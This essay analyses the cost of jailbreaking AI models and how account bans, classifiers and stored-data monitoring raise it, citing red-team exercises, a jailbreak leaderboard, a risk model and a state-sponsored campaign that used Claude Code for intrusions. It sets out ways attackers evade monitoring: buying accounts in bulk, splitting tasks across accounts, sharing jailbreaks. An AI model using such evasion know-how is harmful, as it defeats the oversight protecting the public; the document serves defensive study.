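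Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak in two months. Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail of an unguarded model's. When the graders required detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort from usage logs at 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the announcement's figure of "over 3,000 hours" is cautious. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical to deploy.

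One participant seemed to have succeeded. Anthropic investigated and found that a software error had let participants receive up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues blamed the surrounding software and not the classifiers, but a real attacker would benefit from a failure in either.

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration in which people tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

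The 3,700 hours that produced one universal jailbreak were spread across many participants, who averaged about 11 hours each, and the successful search took place within a single week. The total reflects the number of participants more than the time a determined attacker would need to find such a jailbreak.

Anthropic pointed out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could investigate people who repeatedly set them off and fix the weaknesses those people found. The announcement does not give how many interactions the classifiers flagged, so any estimate of how many accounts the participants would have lost is guesswork.

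*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of a version of the classifiers that needed one-fortieth of the baseline system's computing power. Red teams spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and no attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an undefended model's. That result is better than the demonstration's, but red teams spent less than half as many hours. The paper also uses hours as its main measure of effort.

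### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its red team often measures safeguards by how long they take to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The team needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement and adds that every system the Institute tested was still vulnerable.

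The two times measure somewhat different things. The team spent the ten minutes on the first model reusing a public jailbreak it already knew, but it apparently had to search for a jailbreak on the second. This difference matters more for bans than the 40-fold ratio, because flags come mainly from the search.

One model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological requests but only ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Between providers, times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the slower times to companies' investment in particular safeguards, and says that more capable models are only slightly harder to jailbreak.

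Davies calls time a rough metric. His team has worked on jailbreaks for years, so a beginner would presumably take longer. The time taken also does not show how many flags the testers triggered.

### Fifty-eight dollars, or more than $14,200

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, measured the difficulty in money instead. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) compared the leading models of four providers. The researchers built 1,500 jailbreaks by combining mostly public techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 as chosen by an experienced tester. They tried each jailbreak on 40 harmful requests, then ran the more promising ones on larger sets. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in any one of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

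| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | Universal jailbreaks with expert guidance | Average query cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The last two costs are lower bounds. If a universal jailbreak exists among the combinations that FAR.AI sampled from, Timm and colleagues are 95 percent confident that finding it would cost at least that much.

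The $58 is what FAR.AI spent on queries to Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, usually for a particular subject, and has to confirm that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues adjusted for this and for the many jailbreaks that were near-copies of one another, and estimated the cost at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the subject. The exception was biology, where they found no universal jailbreak for either model. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore wrong that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every subject.

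The ranking is more reliable than the prices. Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their calculation, and the order of the models never changed. The prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and the tests left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which tend to work better against strong safeguards. A model with a zero in the table isn't necessarily secure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

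The prices also leave out the cost of accounts lost to bans, which amounts to setting the flagged-query cost in Debenedetti and colleagues' formula to zero. Timm and colleagues multiply only the price of a query, the number of jailbreaks an attacker has to try, and the number of queries needed to test each one.

### Putting a price on the missing bans

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, its researchers used an automated attack in February 2026 to beat two leading classifiers. The queries cost $210 to $330, and the accounts were exempt from bans. The $330 paid for 660,000 queries. To illustrate how much bans could have added to the cost, suppose the classifier flagged half of those queries and the provider closed an account after every ten flags. The attack would have drawn 330,000 flags and used up 33,000 accounts. At $1 per account, replacing them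 would have cost $33,000, 100 times as much as the queries.

All three assumptions are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The accounts would cost $1,320 at four cents each, the price of Twitter accounts in 2013, and $660,000 at $20 each. If the provider banned accounts after 100 flags instead of ten, every figure would fall by a factor of ten. But even at four cents and ten flags, the accounts would cost four times as much as the queries, so a price that covers only queries could omit most of the expense. It also omits skilled labor, such as the months the UK AI Security Institute had spent on research and development.

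Apart from the cost, the attacker would have to open or buy 33,000 accounts and lose each one after an average of 20 queries, without the provider noticing the pattern.

Smaller searches would lose far fewer accounts. About one in 16 of FAR.AI's random jailbreaks were universal on Grok 4.5, and trying 16 of them on 40 requests each takes 640 requests. If half of those were flagged and every ten flags led to a ban, the search would lose 32 accounts. Accounts at $1 each would raise the cost of a universal jailbreak from $58 to $90, and accounts at $20 each would raise it to about $700. But FAR.AI did not measure how often SpaceXAI flags such requests or bans the people who send them, so bans could add nothing to the real cost.

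Bans would have slowed down the participants in Anthropic's demonstration but cost them little money. Participants averaged about 885 chat interactions each, so on the same assumptions, each would have lost 44 accounts. Replacing those accounts at $1 each would have cost only $44, which is trivial compared with a $20,000 prize. But if each replacement took an hour to obtain and set up, the average participant would have needed 44 hours on top of the 11 they actually spent.

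### A main test and a separate ban test

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, proposed measuring bans this way, as lost time. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Theirs is for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The developer has to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less than a chosen amount of risk.

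Testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and their results vary more, so there are good reasons to exempt them from bans. Clymer and colleagues keep the exemption but add a penalty. In their main evaluation, red-team members try to get answers to a set of harmful requests that experts chose to represent what an attacker would need. The developer tells testers whenever it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. Their pay depends on getting answers quickly, so they have a reason to avoid flags, as a real attacker would.

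A separate ban evaluation determines how much time to add. A different red team tries to get new accounts despite the developer's identity check, and the developer records how long this takes. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the testers could not use. The developer needs to run this test only once for each set of identity checks, and existing studies may already provide the answer.

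Combining the two tests produces a curve for each tester that relates time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests answered. Bans can add a lot to that time. If the Institute had lost ten accounts to bans during its seven-hour search, and each had taken two hours to replace, the total would have been 27 hours.

Clymer and colleagues make a similar correction to account for developers fixing weaknesses. In their example, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could rush through all the requests before the next update, whereas a real attacker can use only a few answers a day. The developer therefore also updates the safeguards during the test whenever a tester has received as many answers as a real attacker could use in a day.

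They also want testing to continue after release, with a red team that can search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them, as attackers can. An ordinary bounty tests the safeguards over a few weeks, but people keep looking for jailbreaks as long as the model is available.

### From extra time to risk

Knowing that an attack takes 27 hours instead of seven is useful only with some idea of how long attackers are willing to keep trying. Clymer and colleagues therefore feed the results into a risk model. For any version of the assistant, the yearly risk R is

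R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to persist. The integral multiplies the chance of success at each length of time by the share of attackers who spend that much time, and adds up the results.

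They calculate this risk with the safeguarded assistant (R_post) and with no assistant (R_none). The difference, R_post − R_none, is the *uplift*, the extra risk that the assistant creates.

The paper's second equation has a misprint. It defines R_none using p_pre, the probability of success with an *unprotected* assistant, but the definitions require p_none, the probability without the assistant. Anyone who copied the equation would never get an uplift above zero, however dangerous the product, because safeguards that slow attackers down can only lower the risk relative to an unprotected assistant.

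Safeguards enter through one further equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of harmful requests the attacker has had answered so far, and Q is the number they would get answered per day with an unprotected assistant, so r/Q is the number of days the work would take without safeguards. E(r) is the total extra time needed to get past the safeguards for those r requests, including time lost to bans. The function p_post gives the probability of success with the safeguarded assistant. The equation means that an attacker makes the same progress as without safeguards, but reaches each stage E(r) days later.

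Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and can use five answers a day. With an unprotected assistant, the work takes 100/5 = 20 days. If finding ways past the classifiers adds 30 days, the total rises to 50. If the attacker also loses 12 accounts and each takes two days to replace, bans add another 24 days, bringing the total to 74. If the attacker would have had a 10 percent chance of success by day 20 with the unprotected assistant, they would have the same chance by day 74 with the safeguarded one.

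Some attackers will have given up by then. If their willingness to persist follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, the share still trying after t days is e^(−t/30):

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist that long |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 51% |
| Safeguards without bans | 50 | 19% |
| Safeguards, with 12 bans costing an hour each | 50.5 | 19% |
| Safeguards, with 12 bans costing two days each | 74 | 8.5% |

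These inputs are all invented, but they show why a ban evaluation would be useful. Twelve bans that each set an attacker back two days cut the number of persistent attackers by more than half. The same 12 bans would make almost no difference if each set the attacker back only an hour, even though the provider would catch the attacker just as often.

To turn these shares into risk, suppose there are 100 attempts a year, and each has a 10 percent chance of success if the attacker completes all 100 requests and no chance otherwise. The expected number of successes is then 5.1 a year without safeguards, 1.9 with safeguards but no bans, and 0.85 with the two-day bans. If 0.5 attempts a year would have succeeded without the assistant, the uplift falls from 4.6 to 1.4 and then to 0.35. A developer with a limit of one extra success a year could release this assistant only if each ban really delayed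 attackers by about two days.

In this model, attackers give up only because the work takes too long. Clymer and colleagues assume that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, even though their hypothetical developer reports the worst cases to the police. If fear of arrest also stops some people, the model understates the effect of monitoring.

### Attackers who plan ahead or work together

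Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and admit that some of its assumptions are false. They respond that a developer can choose values that err towards overstating the risk. This is difficult because several natural ways of choosing the values make bans look more effective than they are.

Adding two days for each ban is reasonable if the attacker waits to lose one account before looking for the next. Someone who orders 12 accounts in advance waits two days only once, and finishes in 52 days instead of 74. About 18 percent of attackers would persist that long, compared with 19 percent who would persist long enough to finish if there were no bans. The merchants selling Twitter accounts whom Thomas and colleagues studied usually filled much larger orders within a day. A ban evaluation should therefore measure how long it takes to replace the twelfth account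 as well as the first.

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, thinks account bans are currently weak because resellers make them cheap to get around. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he says that Anthropic has barred users in China, yet everyone he knows there has a Claude account. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer uses an identity check to make accounts scarce, but Gleave would prefer a minimum deposit, which would not require customers to prove their identity. Unlike a delivery delay, a deposit applies to every account in a bulk order. If the provider kept a $100 deposit after each ban, losing 12 accounts would cost $1,200.

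That might put off many individuals. But Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and a novice near the top of that range could easily afford it. The 33,000 accounts in the earlier calculation would cost $33,000 at $1 each, just over the limit, and $3,300 at 10 cents each.

Clymer and colleagues treat E(r) as varying from person to person, and a developer that used only its mean could also underestimate the risk. Suppose that half of all attackers get past the classifiers with no delay and the other half need 60 days. The mean is still 30 days. Before any bans, 51 percent of the first group and 7 percent of the second would persist long enough to finish. That is 29 percent overall, compared with 19 percent if every attacker needed 30 days. Most of the remaining risk would come from the attackers who faced no delay,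 and they would also draw the fewest flags.

Persistence also varies. An exponential distribution with a 30-day mean implies that few attackers keep trying for months. If one attacker in ten had a mean of a year instead, 26 percent of all attackers would last the 50 days needed without bans, and 16 percent would last the 74 days needed with them. Bans would then stop about two-fifths of the attackers who would otherwise last long enough, instead of more than half, and just over half of those remaining would come from the more persistent tenth. Developers have no good way to measure this distribution, since people planning mass harm don't answer surveys about it. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgment to estimate it.

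Clymer and colleagues also assume that attackers send a safeguarded assistant the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unprotected one. When every request risks a ban, a sensible attacker would ask only the questions they could not answer elsewhere. If 25 of the 100 requests provided most of the benefit, and the delays shrank in proportion, the work would take 18.5 days even with two-day bans, and 54 percent of attackers would persist that long. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is difficult to make in the extreme case where an attacker can do serious harm with only a few answers.

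Attackers can also switch to another assistant. In FAR.AI's comparison, someone who wanted help with explosives could have spent thousands of dollars on Claude Fable 5 without success, or got it from Grok 4.5 for an estimated $164. Clymer and colleagues calculate a single assistant's uplift as the risk it adds to what would exist without it, and that existing risk includes help from rival models. A developer with strict bans could therefore correctly report a small uplift while the attackers it turned away continued with other assistants. Switching might be harder in biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in any of the four models, but attackers could still use open-weight models. According to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break the safeguards of a leading open-weight model.

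The assumption that attempts are independent is probably the weakest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X, partly because companies offer few acceptable ways to report them. They also cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, trains its members in jailbreaking. Those members may be novices in chemistry, but one person can keep the others supplied with accounts and working prompts. When people share jailbreaks like this, one discovery shortens many attempts.

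In the example, a shared universal jailbreak would remove the 30 days of searching and the 12 bans that resulted from flags during the search. The work would again take 20 days, and the share of attackers who persist would rise from 8.5 percent to 51 percent.

Clymer and colleagues do plan for a shared jailbreak. They simulated a deployment in which all safeguards suddenly fail, and found that the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit because attackers still needed time to use the answers. Their hypothetical developer promises to fix such a problem, or restrict access, within a month of identifying it. The three-month figure comes from example settings, and they assumed that news of a jailbreak would not inspire new attempts. Under these assumptions, a developer that needs a month to respond would have only two months to notice the jailbreak. Since a working jailbreak may trigger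 no flags, the developer would probably have to find it in public, buy it, or recognize it in stored conversations.

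## Claude Fable 5: costly jailbreaks and 30 days of stored data

Anthropic has made an argument about a real product similar to the one Clymer and colleagues made about an imaginary developer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it did not promise to stop every jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published three days later, explains that the company suspected no provider could make a model perfectly resistant, and thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks "very expensive to produce" and other jailbreaks narrow, and to use monitoring to shut down any attack that succeeded.

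Cost and monitoring support each other in this plan, because a longer search gives reviewers more time to notice it and close the account.

Anthropic did not say how expensive "very expensive" was. FAR.AI later gave a lower bound of $14,200, counting only the cost of queries. Before the release, testers spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, so a skilled team might need much less time than that total suggests. CyberScoop noted that Anthropic did not say whether its testers had found partial jailbreaks.

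Attackers also have a lot to gain from jailbreaking Fable 5. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. The two products differ only in their safeguards, so a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could give an attacker much of Mythos 5's capability.

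### Blocking more than necessary

Fable 5's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four groups, which Anthropic described after the launch. The classifiers block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk tasks that both attackers and security professionals perform, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability). The other two groups, low-risk tasks and plainly benign ones such as debugging, are acceptable in principle. But as a safety margin, the classifiers only allow requests that look very clearly safe, so they also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones.

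Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It went further in biology, where it blocked almost all queries at launch, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. With a wider margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only harmless material that was blocked out of caution.

A wide margin flags more of an attacker's attempts, but it also flags many innocent people, so each flag is weaker evidence for a ban. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions included a blocked request that the company passed to another model. Suppose that 50,000 of every million sessions were flagged, attackers were behind 100 of the million, and the classifiers caught them all. Only one in 500 flagged sessions would then be an attacker's. No provider could ban people on the basis of one such flag, so it would have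 to wait for repeated flags or look for other evidence. An attacker would be flagged more often, but it would also take more flags to lose an account.

Anthropic usually passes a blocked request to a weaker Opus model for an answer and notifies the user of the switch. This *fallback* makes mistaken blocks less annoying for innocent users, but it also lets attackers see at once that an attempt has failed. They can therefore count their flags, much as the attackers on image filters could.

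*Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. The charge applies to biology, the development of advanced AI models, and *distillation*, which means using one model's answers to train another. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) would cost one cent.

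If an account is banned after ten flags, each flag costs an attacker a tenth of the account's price. That is 0.4 cents for a four-cent account, which is less than the charge for a blocked request. For a $20 account it is $2, and the charge would add little to that. Either way, the charge only removes a discount, since blocked requests would otherwise be free.

Anthropic still does not charge for cybersecurity requests that it blocks before any output. It explains that the categories it does charge for had the lowest rates of false alarms. It is reasonable not to bill customers for requests blocked by mistake, but this policy makes failed attempts cheapest in the field where Anthropic had the most reason to worry about attackers.

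### Why the monitoring needs stored data

Before Fable 5, some business customers could use any generally available Claude model under *zero data retention*, meaning that none of their requests or answers were stored. Anthropic ended this for Fable 5 and other models of similar capability, and required requests and answers to be stored for 30 days, even when customers reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Nothing changed for ordinary consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule therefore meant that attackers who had, or had stolen, access through a business could no longer use these models without their requests being stored.

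A provider that deletes all data immediately cannot compare a request with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. A curious student might send any one of them, but hundreds together are clearly a search for a jailbreak. A provider could count flags without storing the text, which would expose a clumsy search. But the count would not show whether the flagged requests had anything in common, and it would miss every unflagged request, including the one that succeeded.

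Some misuse never triggers a flag because each part looks harmless on its own. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Together, the two conversations give some reason to suspect an attack. If the person uses a different account for each, the provider also has to link the accounts, which requires data from both to compare.

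Storing data also gives Anthropic its best response to shared jailbreaks. When it learns of a new jailbreak from a researcher or a public post, it can search the previous 30 days of data for other people who used the same jailbreak.

The jailbreak searches that testers have reported took hours of work, so 30 days of stored data is enough to cover them. An attacker could spread a search over several months, and Anthropic would then delete the unflagged early attempts before the later ones arrived. However, flagged conversations can be kept longer, and some attackers will not be willing to wait that long. Anthropic has said that detection requires storage for "a meaningful period of time", but it has not argued that the period has to be 30 days, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

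By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the data stored under this rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. The certainty of a ban therefore depends heavily on how well the automated systems search the stored data. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic set a target date of January 1, 2027, about seven months after Fable 5 went on sale, for a system that investigates attacks across many users with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products.

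### The June suspension

Within days of the launch, a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed on X to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. A report by Amazon researchers had much larger consequences. They had bypassed the safeguards and gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

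After learning of the report, the US government ordered Anthropic on the afternoon of June 12 to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Account bans have a similar weakness, because a company that cannot tell a customer's nationality will also struggle to tell whether a new customer is someone it has already banned.

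The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details, and the public account of its concern comes mostly from Anthropic. The company understood that officials believed someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. It argued against recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, because applying that standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

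The comparison with other models is strong evidence that these answers did little harm, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because it does not show what the same method could have revealed in other software. Anthropic called the case borderline and said it involved only routine defensive work. Yet its own list of categories puts exploit development in the high-risk group that Fable 5 is supposed to block.

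The two sides also seem to have disagreed about what counts as failure. Anthropic had said from the start that some jailbreaks would succeed, and asked people to judge its safeguards by how difficult a jailbreak was and how much it helped the attacker. In the order, officials treated one reported bypass as reason enough to restrict the model. To apply Anthropic's standard, they would have needed to know how many attempts the Amazon researchers made and whether the monitoring detected them. Neither of Anthropic's posts about the suspension includes this information.

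Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 was available again the next day. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

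A classifier that blocks 99 percent of attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. But they would fail 99 times on average before the first success, and if each account were banned after ten flags, they would lose nine accounts. The classifier is therefore much more valuable if somebody acts on the flags. This calculation probably overstates the attacker's chances, because Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail needed for an attack.

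The new classifier also interrupted ordinary coding and debugging more often. Anthropic partly reversed this with the next version. Its September 2026 announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, says that users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, partly because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. The change came less than three months after the suspension and allowed most of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to get.

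### A scale for jailbreaks that leaves out bans

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

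| Axis | Low score | High score | Does it measure effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts | No |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack | No |
| Ease of weaponization | Using it takes skill and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Yes, the effort of using it |
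| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public | Yes, the effort of obtaining it |

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious then, but the same result would score zero today because every scanner detects it. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that jailbreak would presumably score zero too. Anthropic made that argument to the government before it drafted the scale, so outsiders have reason to examine the capability gain score closely.

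None of the axes measures flags or bans. Two jailbreaks might each work about once in 200 tries, but the classifiers might flag 190 of the failures with one and only five with the other. If each account were banned after ten flags, the first would lose the attacker 19 accounts and the second none. If the jailbreaks were otherwise alike, they would get the same score on the scale, although Anthropic's monitoring would be far more likely to stop the first. Counting flags before success, as Debenedetti and colleagues suggested for image filters, would distinguish them.

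The scale handles sharing sensibly. It scores ease of weaponization assuming the attacker already has the method, so the difficulty of the original search affects only the discoverability score. If the finder publishes the jailbreak, that score rises to its maximum. The description "very expensive to produce" therefore applies only to the first attacker.

Anthropic has adopted some of the scale's language. In June, it said no tester had found a *universal* jailbreak of Fable 5. In September, it said it had found no evidence of a *critical-severity* jailbreak of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. If "critical" means what it does on the scale, the September statement would still be true if testers had found a jailbreak one level down, at CJS-3.

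### Flags that go to the customer

Many businesses accepted the reasons for storing data but could not let Anthropic hold theirs. Banks, law firms and drug companies must follow strict rules about who may see certain information, and letting another company store it can require notifying clients and rewriting contracts. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers.

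EFS still stores requests and answers, but in the customer's own cloud account and under the customer's own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. They alert the customer to anything they find. The customer's staff then decide what to do, and no one at Anthropic has to review it. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses can adopt the storage, encryption and fully automated review separately.

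The public beta followed in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that each alert is a "Safety Case" that contains neither the requests nor the answers. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leave its systems.

Whether this makes enforcement more certain depends on who the attacker is. Someone using a stolen password is probably worse off, because the customer is also a victim and has good reason to cut off access quickly. An employee who misuses the company's account may also have more to fear than before, since an employer knows who its staff are and can dismiss them or call the police.

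The arrangement is weakest when the customer ignores its alerts or is itself the attacker. Help Net Security tells security managers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". The earlier example of a 22 percent chance of a ban assumed that reviewers acted on half of the cases that reached them. If a customer acted on nine in ten, the chance per attempt would rise to about 40 percent, and if it acted on one in ten, it would fall to 4.5 percent. Over ten independent attempts, a ban would be nearly certain with the first customer and have a 37 percent chance with the second. But the attempts would not be independent, since a business that has nobody watching the alerts will miss all of them.

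A dishonest customer would receive the warnings about its own conduct. Anthropic reduces this risk by deciding which organizations are eligible, and its classifiers still block individual requests. OpenAI has more scope to act than Anthropic does, because its system for customers whose data it does not hold sends alerts to OpenAI staff.

EFS may also make it harder to link the parts of an attack that runs through several businesses. Each customer sees alerts about its own accounts and cannot compare them with a competitor's. Automated systems could make the comparison if the companies that operate them allowed it, but that is harder when Amazon or Google runs the monitoring inside its own cloud. Anthropic has also not disclosed the length of the rolling window, so outsiders cannot tell how slowly an attacker would have to work to escape it.

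### The rules for Fable 5.2

The June rule still applies by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5.2 as subject to it from November 9, 2026, with data stored for at least 30 days on every platform. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported in September that subscribers outside the enterprise plans would stay under the rule. EFS therefore doesn't help an individual who opens an account to look for a jailbreak. Fable 5.2 also keeps the fallback, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* points to verification programs that can adjust the safeguards for security teams and biologists whose work suffers.

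*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that large customers could now keep requests and answers on their own servers. Eligible organizations that have not yet moved to EFS can instead use Fable 5.2 for their internal applications with no data stored. Anthropic calls this option temporary and can withdraw it after misuse. Its usage policy, classifiers and enforcement systems still apply.

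For those organizations, the temporary arrangement reopens the gap that Anthropic closed in June. Anthropic's classifiers can still screen each request, but no one can review a month of traffic for patterns. These customers are probably among the least likely to attack anyone, but they are attractive targets for credential thieves. Anthropic had cited stolen enterprise credentials as a kind of misuse that is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior.

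## Misuse spread across many accounts, and monitors that link them

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude Code, its coding tool, to break into organizations' computer systems. It attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved each major step.

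The group divided its work into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own, and spread them across accounts. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the record of a December 2025 hearing, includes testimony from Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities. He described "a sophisticated network of many accounts" that used separate copies of the model for different parts of the attacks.

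The campaign's persistence led to its detection. One of Anthropic's automated systems triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Over the next ten days, investigators combined evidence from separate sessions and closed each account as they identified it. Some of the evidence was visible only in the overall pattern of activity. Graham said the operators kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays.

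Two weeks is a long time for an attack this fast. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, find a weakness and gain a foothold, and a person took at most ten minutes to review its work. The bans cut the group off from those accounts, but only after some break-ins had succeeded. Neither Anthropic's report nor Graham's testimony says how many accounts the company closed, but both say it was developing better ways to investigate large operations spread across many accounts.

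### From one user's history to everyone's

The idea of judging requests together comes from the same research on image classifiers that produced the flagged-query cost. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) noticed that someone looking for a picture that fools a classifier usually sends long runs of nearly identical pictures. Their detector stored each user's recent queries and measured the average distance between each new picture and the most similar earlier ones. If that distance fell below a threshold, the provider would cancel the account. They set the threshold to flag 0.1 percent of the ordinary pictures used to calibrate it.

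They judged the detector by how many accounts an attacker would need to succeed. Carlini later worked with Debenedetti on the formula for the cost of lost accounts.

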